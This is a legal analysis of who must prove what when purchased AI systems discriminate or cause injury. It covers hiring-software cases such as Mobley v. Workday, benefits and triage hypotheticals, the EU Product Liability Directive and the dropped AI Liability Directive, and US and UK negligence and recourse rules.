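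California's employment regulations on automated-decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them. Employers must keep the relevant records, including data from these systems, for four years. A claimant who sues two years after an employer rejected her should therefore still have records to examine.

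The regulations also make "evidence, or the lack of evidence" of anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. Courts can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. This does not shift the burden of persuasion or make testing compulsory. But a claimant can use an employer's lack of testing in her argument, and her case may be even stronger if the employer found a large gap and ignored it.

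The definition of an employer's agent includes companies that perform functions such as screening applicants on the employer's behalf, even when they use automated systems. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court had already held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable if it has at least five employees. The case involved a medical screening company, but its reasoning can also apply to a software vendor.

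### Suing the vendor in Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on vendor liability began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

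Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment-agency theory but let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their own job, deciding which applicants to reject. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria.

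In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide collective action under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that she did so even though the applicants sought different jobs and the employers may have used Workday's recommendations in different ways. The main question for all of them was whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the collective could be very large. Two months later, Lin extended it to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled HiredScore.

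Workday then argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had taken that position in other cases, according to HR Dive, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. She let the plaintiffs amend certain disability and California claims (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026)).

The California claims survived Workday's next attempt to have them dismissed, in June. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this position "odd" at a hearing, because it seemed to expose Workday to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world". Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in early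 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age claims.

These rulings concern who may sue and whom they may sue. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the case has not established how much of the tool's workings a vendor must disclose. The two sides were still arguing about evidence in early 2026, when Workday complained that the plaintiffs had filed a joint letter on disclosure without its consent, according to Mealey's. To prove an impact, the plaintiffs need the code less than they need records of who applied, how the software rated them and who advanced. They may need to know more about the design to answer Workday's defence.

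The exception for inseparable elements may not help the older applicants, because Congress added it to Title VII and not to the age law. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that age claimants must still isolate a specific practice. The plaintiffs can name the whole recommendation system as that practice, which is how Lin treated it when she allowed the collective action. The employer also has an easier defence under the age law, since it need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

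The reseller of the benefits tool resembles Workday more than the frontier model's developer does. The city gave the reseller the job of ranking claims, while the developer only supplied a general model and may not know about the city. A claimant would find it harder to argue that the city had delegated anything to the developer.

In a similar housing case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, applicants who paid part of their rent with government housing vouchers sued a company whose scores helped landlords choose tenants. They said the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in 2023, and the company settled for about $2.3 million the following year without admitting liability.

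### Whether a vendor's assurances protect the buyer

A buyer can sue its vendor over a false assurance but can seldom use that assurance as a defence against the person the buyer harmed. Disparate-impact law concerns a practice's effects, so the employer's honest belief in the seller's claims makes little difference. The 1978 US hiring guidelines reject "promotional literature" and sellers' testimonials as evidence that a selection test is valid. Even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, a brochure will remain poor proof of business necessity. Adding the vendor as a defendant, as in *Mobley*, doesn't release the employer.

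In Finland, an equality tribunal held the lender Svea Ekonomi responsible for discriminating against a man who had wanted credit for online purchases. The lender had used a credit score that drew on statistics from an outside provider. The score gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and it also depended on age and place of residence.

Under section 112 of Britain's Equality Act, a company that knowingly helps someone discriminate is also liable, unless it reasonably relied on that person's statement that the act was lawful. The reseller could therefore sometimes use the city's assurance as a defence, but the city has no matching defence based on the reseller's. Untested assurances don't satisfy the city's equality duty either, as South Wales Police discovered.

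The vendor's test report is more useful. If it contains error counts for each group on similar claims, the city can offer it as evidence, preferably with the results of its own test. An indemnity may repay the city, but only after the applicant has won.

### The benefits claim in three legal systems

The governing law depends on where the applicant lives and on why she thinks the tool selected her.

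| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability claim about benefits | National law and human-rights treaties | Equality Act 2010, section 29 | Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act, plus section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act if the programme receives federal money |
| Ethnic-origin claim about benefits | Directive 2000/43 | The same section | Title VI, but private claimants must prove intentional discrimination |
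| What she must show first | Under the directive, facts that suggest discrimination | Facts from which a court could find discrimination | For disability, usually that she lacks meaningful access to the benefit |
| What the city must then prove | That it did not discriminate, or that the practice is justified | The same | Less settled for disability claims than under Title VII |
| If the city withholds its test results | The court may count this against it | The court may, but need not, count this against it | She can ask the court to order disclosure |

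The EU's Directive 2000/78 forbids disability discrimination at work but excludes payments from state social-security schemes. The applicant therefore could not rely on its shared burden of proof and would depend on her own country's law, which may be more generous. If she believed that the tool had selected her because of her ethnic origin, Directive 2000/43 would apply, since it covers social protection. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that the directives also do not protect people from unequal treatment based on their income, which a benefits tool could easily cause.

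Suppose a test for ethnic origin produced the same figures as the earlier one for disability, with the tool flagging 14% of the minority's claims and 10% of others. With 2,000 claims, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and a court could reasonably presume discrimination. With 500 claims, the interval included zero, but the claimant could still succeed because the directive requires facts that suggest discrimination and sets no statistical threshold. Her case would be stronger under *Meister* if the city had also refused to hand over a larger test.

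The city might reply that the minority's claims contain more overpayments and that the tool wrongly flags the same share of correct claims in both groups. This would help to justify the gap but would not be enough. The city must prove that it has a legitimate aim, such as preventing overpayments, and that the tool is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The city will struggle to show that it needs the tool if a simple formula finds almost as many fraudulent claims with a smaller gap, but it has a much better argument if the tool finds far more.

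In Britain, the applicant can bring her disability claim directly, because section 29 covers public functions and section 136 applies to claims under it. She would normally have six months to sue in the county court. The 2,000 claims give her good evidence of indirect discrimination, and under *Essop* she does not have to explain the gap. The city would again have to justify it.

The paired test could give her a stronger claim. In that test, the tool flagged claims more often when they mentioned a disability, which suggests that the disability itself sometimes changes the result. That could be direct disability discrimination, which the city cannot justify however much fraud the tool finds. But a small average effect does not prove that her disability changed the result in her case. If the city has kept the model version and settings, an expert could run her claim 100 times as written and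 100 times with the disability removed. If the tool flagged it 90 times in the first set and 30 in the second, she would have strong evidence that the disability affected her own result. If the tool flagged it 90 times in both sets, the city could rebut the allegation of direct discrimination, though perhaps not the allegation of indirect discrimination.

The same figures would probably help a claimant less in the United States. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court considered Tennessee's decision to cover only 14 days of hospital care a year under Medicaid. About 27% of disabled patients who used hospital services needed more than that, compared with about 8% of others. The Court assumed that section 504 covers some disparate impacts but still ruled for the state, because disabled patients had meaningful access to the same 14 days. A difference of 4 percentage points in who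 faces a fraud check looks weak next to that gap of about 19 points.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether individuals can bring these claims. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, allowed disparate-impact claims under Title II in *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021), but the Sixth Circuit had rejected them under section 504 in 2019. The applicant's case would be stronger if the checks did more than inconvenience her, for example if the city stopped her payments and demanded documents that her disability prevented her from collecting in time. She could then argue that the city had denied her meaningful access or refused a reasonable change to its procedure. She could also make the due-process claim from *Goldberg*, which requires no statistics about other tenants.

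## Who must prove what in a claim for injury or loss

A purchased AI system can injure people or cost them money without discriminating against anyone. To win compensation, a claimant ordinarily has to prove that the defendant was at fault or supplied a defective product, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused it. Chambers' *Defective by design* observes that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people those products injure, and that this gap has long held back claims about sophisticated technology.

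Suppose a public hospital buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The vendor built it on a frontier model. A man arrives with early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool ranks him as safe to wait, a nurse accepts the ranking, and a doctor sees him four hours later. Surgeons have to amputate his foot. He can easily prove the damage, but one wrong ranking doesn't prove a defect, because every method of triage misses some patients. To prove causation, he must also show that a sound tool would have ranked him higher, and even the developer may be unable to tell him whether it would have.

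### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and its preamble mentions AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, without the new help for claimants described below.

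The vendor is the manufacturer of the triage tool, and the frontier model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. The hospital is normally not a manufacturer, but it would become one if it developed a tool for its own use, or substantially modified the vendor's tool outside the vendor's control and then put it into service.

The patient must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but Article 9 helps him get the evidence. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant cannot refuse just because the evidence contains a trade secret, though the court can keep the secret confidential. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's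 survey, notes that this may mean compiling material instead of handing over files as they are.

Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect or causation in five situations.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The vendor refuses to hand over the tool's logs |
| The tool breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | Defect | The vendor skipped a test that medical-device law requires |
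| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | Defect | The tool scored him on another patient's blood pressure |
| The tool is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | Causation | The tool overlooks sepsis, and untreated sepsis destroys tissue |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Experts have the logs but cannot say why the tool ranked him low |

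The safety rules include the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but those don't apply to triage tools until December 2027 at the earliest. An ordinary low ranking, even if wrong, would probably not count as an obvious malfunction, because it looks just like a correct one.

The last row fits technically opaque systems well. According to the preamble, a court can find the difficulty excessive without the claimant having to explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", and how much the presumption then helps depends on the country. German judges normally require something close to personal certainty, so accepting likelihood lowers the standard considerably. Irish judges already ask only whether a fact is more probable than not. If "likely" means the same thing, an Irish claimant who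 can show it hardly needs the presumption.

### How the vendor can answer

The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence this takes, but the presumptions would have little purpose if merely raising doubts were enough. The vendor could rebut a presumed defect or presumed causation without explaining the model. To rebut a defect, it could offer a large test showing that the tool rarely misses sepsis, or save the exact version and show that it ranks the patient correctly when given accurate data. To rebut causation, it could call a doctor to testify that the patient would probably have lost his foot anyway.

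A vendor also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence. It depends on what the most advanced knowledge would have revealed, not on what this vendor knew. A defect can be discoverable even if nobody can see inside the frontier model that produced it. If running 1,000 old sepsis cases through the tool would have revealed the problem, the defence should fail. The defence is more plausible for a fault that appears only with a very rare combination of symptoms.

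The vendor is also held to new knowledge that emerges while it controls the product, for example through updates. If another hospital publishes evidence of the fault in March, a vendor that still controls its tool in June can't rely on what experts knew at launch. The defence also varies by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic-engineering products.

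### Proving the triage claim

Suppose hospital records show that the tool ranked 30 of 200 sepsis patients too low, while nurses without it had missed 10 of 200 similar patients. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, and patients are surely entitled to expect a tool that does no worse than the nurses. The man doesn't have to find the fault inside the model. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof that it was itself faulty. This reasoning applies even better to software, because every copy of a version is the same.

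Causation is harder to prove. If sound triage would still have missed 5% of these patients and the tool missed 15%, the chance that he was one of the extra misses is (15 − 5)/15, or about 67%. If 20% of patients like him lose a foot even with prompt treatment and 50% do after a four-hour delay, the chance that the delay caused him to lose his foot is (50 − 20)/50, or 60%. Each link is more likely than not to hold, but if they are independent, the chance that both hold is only about 40%.

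A judge who decided each link separately would find both proved and rule for the patient, but one who asked only whether a sound tool would have saved his foot would rule against him. Under the presumption of causation, he does not have to prove either link, although the vendor could use the 40% figure in rebuttal.

The patient's position improves if the vendor withholds the logs. To get a court order for disclosure, he only has to show that his claim is plausible, perhaps with his medical records and the hospital's count of missed cases. If the vendor refuses to comply, the court presumes a defect. It can then presume causation too, since amputation is a known result of untreated sepsis, but only if a presumed defect counts as an "established" one, which the directive doesn't quite settle. The patient would then have proved little more than his injury, and the vendor would have to disprove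 the defect or the causal link.

A vendor that never kept logs may do better in court than one that hides them, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The preamble partly addresses this by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as one that breaks a safety rule. But the AI Act's logging duty for triage tools has been postponed, so until it takes effect a hospital should keep its own record of each ranking. Article 9 also applies only to the defendant, so if the developer has the logs, the patient may have to sue the developer as well.

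### The developer as component maker

A developer is liable alongside the vendor if its model was defective, made the whole tool defective, and was built into the tool with the vendor's authorisation. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company. Under the directive, a third party's mistake, such as the nurse's failure to notice his symptoms, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes him. Contract terms can't limit his claim either.

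The developer has its own defence if it proves that the defect came from the design of the vendor's product or from instructions the vendor gave it. For example, a developer could argue that its model read the symptoms correctly but that the vendor had prompted it to prioritise chest pain. To prove this, it could run the patient's case with and without that part of the prompt. If the vendor kept no copy of its instructions, neither company may be able to prove which was responsible. The patient may still win, because the vendor is liable for defective components as well as for its own work.

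The directive also largely removes the common defence that the product was not defective when it left the factory. A manufacturer cannot use it if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. A developer that replaces its model every few months, or a vendor that accepts the replacement, therefore takes on the risk of each new version.

### Where the directive has become law

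A directive binds companies only once national parliaments have written it into their own law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith. The Bundestag passed Germany's law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The German law applies from the December deadline and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

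Other countries are late. Januschewsky reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In September the Dutch government was still answering a parliamentary committee's questions about its bill (*Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026). Reed Smith's summer survey found a draft law in Italy, only preparatory work in France, and no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

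A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private vendor. A judge must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. But if the old national law clearly requires the patient to prove the defect himself, he may lose a case he would have won in Germany.

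### Why the applicant's lost rent is not covered

The directive compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive also covers financial losses that result from such damage, so the patient can recover the wages he loses because of his amputation. The housing applicant lost income too, but not because of an injury. Her loss is a pure economic loss, which the preamble excludes, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault when an agent harms a person, but not when it loses someone's money.

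If the stopped payments caused a diagnosed depression, the applicant might claim for the illness and the cost of treatment. She would not recover the missing rent, because the illness didn't cause that loss. She would also have to show that the tool for checking claims lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which is awkward to argue because the software has no physical contact with anyone.

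She can recover the unpaid benefit by appealing against the city's decision. For further losses, such as the cost of an eviction, the GDPR may offer more than product liability. Article 82 allows compensation for financial and emotional harm. She must prove that the city broke the regulation, perhaps by stopping her payments automatically without a legal basis, and that this caused her loss. The city must then prove that it was "not in any way responsible". The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 that claimants don't have to prove that a data controller was at fault. But she must still prove causation, and Article 82 doesn't help her if the city followed the data-protection rules and the tool made a mistake.

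### The AI liability law that the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who must prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. It would also have created a presumption of a causal link between a company's fault and the system's output, which is the link that opacity makes hardest to prove.

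To use that presumption, a claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. For example, if the applicant proved that the reseller had skipped required tests, the reseller could reply under ordinary fault rules that nobody knows whether testing would have changed her ranking. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed that testing would have changed it, unless the reseller showed otherwise. She might then have recovered money, depending on which losses national law covered.

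The proposal's preamble excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI system only provided information or advice, a limitation that its supporters seldom mention. If an officer read the ranking, looked at the file and stopped the payments, the presumption would probably not have applied. The patient could have faced the same problem because the nurse accepted the triage ranking.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari,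 a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

Kokalari's argument overlooks the difference between regulating a company and compensating someone it has harmed. The AI Act lets regulators fine the reseller, but the applicant receives none of that money. Opponents of a new law have a better argument in the Product Liability Directive, which already covers most physical injuries and goes further than the dropped proposal by requiring no fault. That leaves pure economic loss and claims against buyers that are not manufacturers, such as the hospital or the city. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, makes the case for a new European approach in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

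Until there is one, these cases are decided under national laws, which differ widely. In Germany, for instance, the general negligence rule covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss, which a separate rule on officials' breaches of duty can cover. A claimant must usually still identify whether the developer, the reseller or the city was at fault, and prove it. If each was slightly careless and nobody can tell which mistake lowered her ranking, she may lose against all three.

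### Injury claims in the United States

Each American state has its own injury law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-assessment tool that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. A man released under that system had been charged with killing her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under state law, partly because it provided information and recommendations. A triage vendor could make a similar argument.

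In May 2025, by contrast, Judge Anne Conway let product-liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* where they concerned the design of the company's app and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbots. Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the model was defective.

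In many states, someone who alleges a defective design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed. The alternative need not be a different model, so this is less of an obstacle for an opaque tool than it sounds. The patient could propose a simple rule that sends anyone with very low blood pressure straight to a doctor. He may have an easier case in California. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once he shows that the design caused his injury, a court can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The *Barker* court placed that burden on manufacturers because they have most of the relevant evidence.

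American claimants can demand extensive evidence before trial, but only if it still exists. After a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company said it could not find certain crash data, but the claimants' expert recovered it from the car's computer. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. When lost electronic records cannot be recovered, a federal court may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The patient would therefore have to prove intent, whereas under the EU directive he need only show that the vendor failed to disclose evidence it had.

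#### The contractor's defence

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) may protect a vendor to the federal government from liability. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed into the sea. His father said the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

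The contractor must prove all three points, and a seller of an opaque tool would struggle to prove the first. An agency that buys a commercial triage tool normally specifies what it should do, not how it should rank patients, and the agency cannot approve a design that nobody can describe. The defence is more likely to work if the agency dictated the feature that caused the harm, such as a limit on how many patients the tool may mark as urgent. Like Colorado's disclosure rule, the duty to warn covers only dangers the contractor knows about. Courts disagree about how far *Boyle* applies outside military equipment, and its reasoning rests on protecting federal interests, so a reseller that supplies a city normally can't rely on it.

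#### Suing a public body

If the hospital belongs to the federal government, the patient can sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act but must prove negligence or another wrongful act. The Act doesn't allow strict liability or claims over choices that involve policy judgment. The government could argue that choosing a triage tool involves such judgment.

A patient injured by a federal agency's AI system could cite *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a dose of oral vaccine as a baby, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required test data. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory requirement. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, so the patient could argue that the agency had no discretion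 to skip the test. The government would answer that the memorandum allows waivers and creates no rights for the public. Even if the patient won that argument, he would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the fault.

States and cities have their own immunities, and many also limit how much an injured person can recover. The applicant may have a better chance with a constitutional claim. After Michigan's automated system falsely accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, the state's Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages for being deprived of property without due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million.

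She could also bring a federal claim against the city if its own policy denied her a fair procedure. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Supreme Court let school officials try to prove that they would have suspended pupils even after a proper hearing, in which case the pupils could not recover for the suspension itself. By the same reasoning, a city that had stopped her payments without a hearing would bear the burden of proving that she would have lost them anyway, and the ranking alone would not be enough to prove it.

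### Injury claims in the United Kingdom

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link without the help of the new presumptions. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so a cloud-based triage tool may fall outside it. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new directive by the same December deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

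In the rest of the UK, the patient would probably sue the hospital for negligence. *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is a close precedent. A receptionist told Michael Darnley, who had a head injury, that he would wait up to five hours, although a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home, and the delay left him with permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust responsible for the misleading information. A hospital could similarly be liable if its staff relied on a tool it had never checked. But the patient would have to prove that a careful hospital would have tested the tool or questioned its ranking. A hidden mistake by the vendor would not by itself make the hospital careless.

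British law is strict about causation in cases of medical delay. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently dismissed a lump that turned out to be cancer. The delay reduced the patient's chance of being free of the disease after ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost his case by three votes to two, because even prompt treatment would probably not have cured him. The triage patient would have a stronger case, since prompt treatment would probably have saved his foot.

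The applicant is less likely to win damages for negligence. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), an official wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit. The man won his appeal and then sued for negligence, but the Court of Appeal held that the official owed him no duty of care, because Parliament had provided the appeal as his remedy. A court would probably treat a mistaken AI ranking the same way.

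In July 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI that covers how opacity and long supply chains could leave a person with nobody to hold responsible. The Commission's latest programme of work includes a review of product liability, which covers whether the 1987 Act suits software and AI, and a separate project on automated decisions by public bodies. The benefits tool falls within the second project, which could matter more to the applicant than a new definition of "product".

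Parliament has already dealt with this problem for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays someone injured by a car that was driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The injured person must show that the car caused the accident but doesn't have to prove a fault in its software. A similar rule for public hospitals would make the hospital pay first, which seems fair to the patient as long as the hospital can then recover the money from the vendor.

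### How the buyer gets its money back

A buyer, such as a hospital, that has paid an injured patient and then sues the vendor or developer normally bears the burden of proof initially. It must show that the vendor or developer broke a promise in the contract or was legally responsible for the injury. If the hospital lost the patient's case, the court may have based its ruling on staff mistakes rather than a defect in the tool. Liability caps can also reduce what the hospital recovers, though they do not affect the patient's claim under the EU directive.

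Article 5 of the directive allows someone who has taken over a patient's rights, by law or by contract, to bring the patient's claim. An EU hospital that settles with a patient should therefore have the patient transfer those rights as part of the settlement. The hospital could then ask for disclosure under Article 9 and use the presumptions in Article 10, instead of having to prove what the vendor did wrong under the contract.

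French law makes public hospitals liable without fault when their equipment fails. The EU Court of Justice upheld this rule in 2011, after a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery in Besançon, but required that the hospital be able to bring the manufacturer into the case. If French judges apply the rule to triage software, an injured patient will be compensated without proving anyone's fault, and the hospital will have to pursue any claim against the vendor.

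The vendor's claim against the developer is the weakest. The directive lets a company that has compensated the patient seek recourse from others liable for the same damage, but it leaves the details to national law and doesn't clearly extend the patient's presumptions to that dispute. Suppose the vendor refused to disclose its logs, lost to the patient because of the presumption and paid €300,000. To recover from the developer, it would have to prove that the model was defective and that its own instructions were not to blame. Without the logs it probably couldn't, so it would bear the whole loss. Even a vendor that disclosed everything could lose to both the patient and the developer because the fault was too difficult to trace.

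Under the directive, a vendor can also make a binding waiver of recourse against a small software company that supplies a component. This exception won't protect a frontier developer, but it could leave a vendor paying for harm caused by a fault in a small firm's document reader.

In Britain, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the hospital claim a fair share from anyone else liable to the patient for the same damage. If the hospital settled with the patient in good faith, it only has to prove that it would have been liable if the facts he alleged were true. It must still prove that the vendor was liable to him. If the vendor was not negligent and its software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the hospital will have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

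American commercial law offers a way to avoid proving the same facts twice. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer sued over a seller's goods can notify the seller and invite it to join the defence. A seller that does not join is bound by the court's findings on any facts common to that case and the buyer's later claim against it. German procedure has a similar notice. The hospital should send one as soon as the patient sues, and the vendor should send one to the developer. If the court then finds that the model failed to detect sepsis, the developer cannot require the vendor to prove it again.
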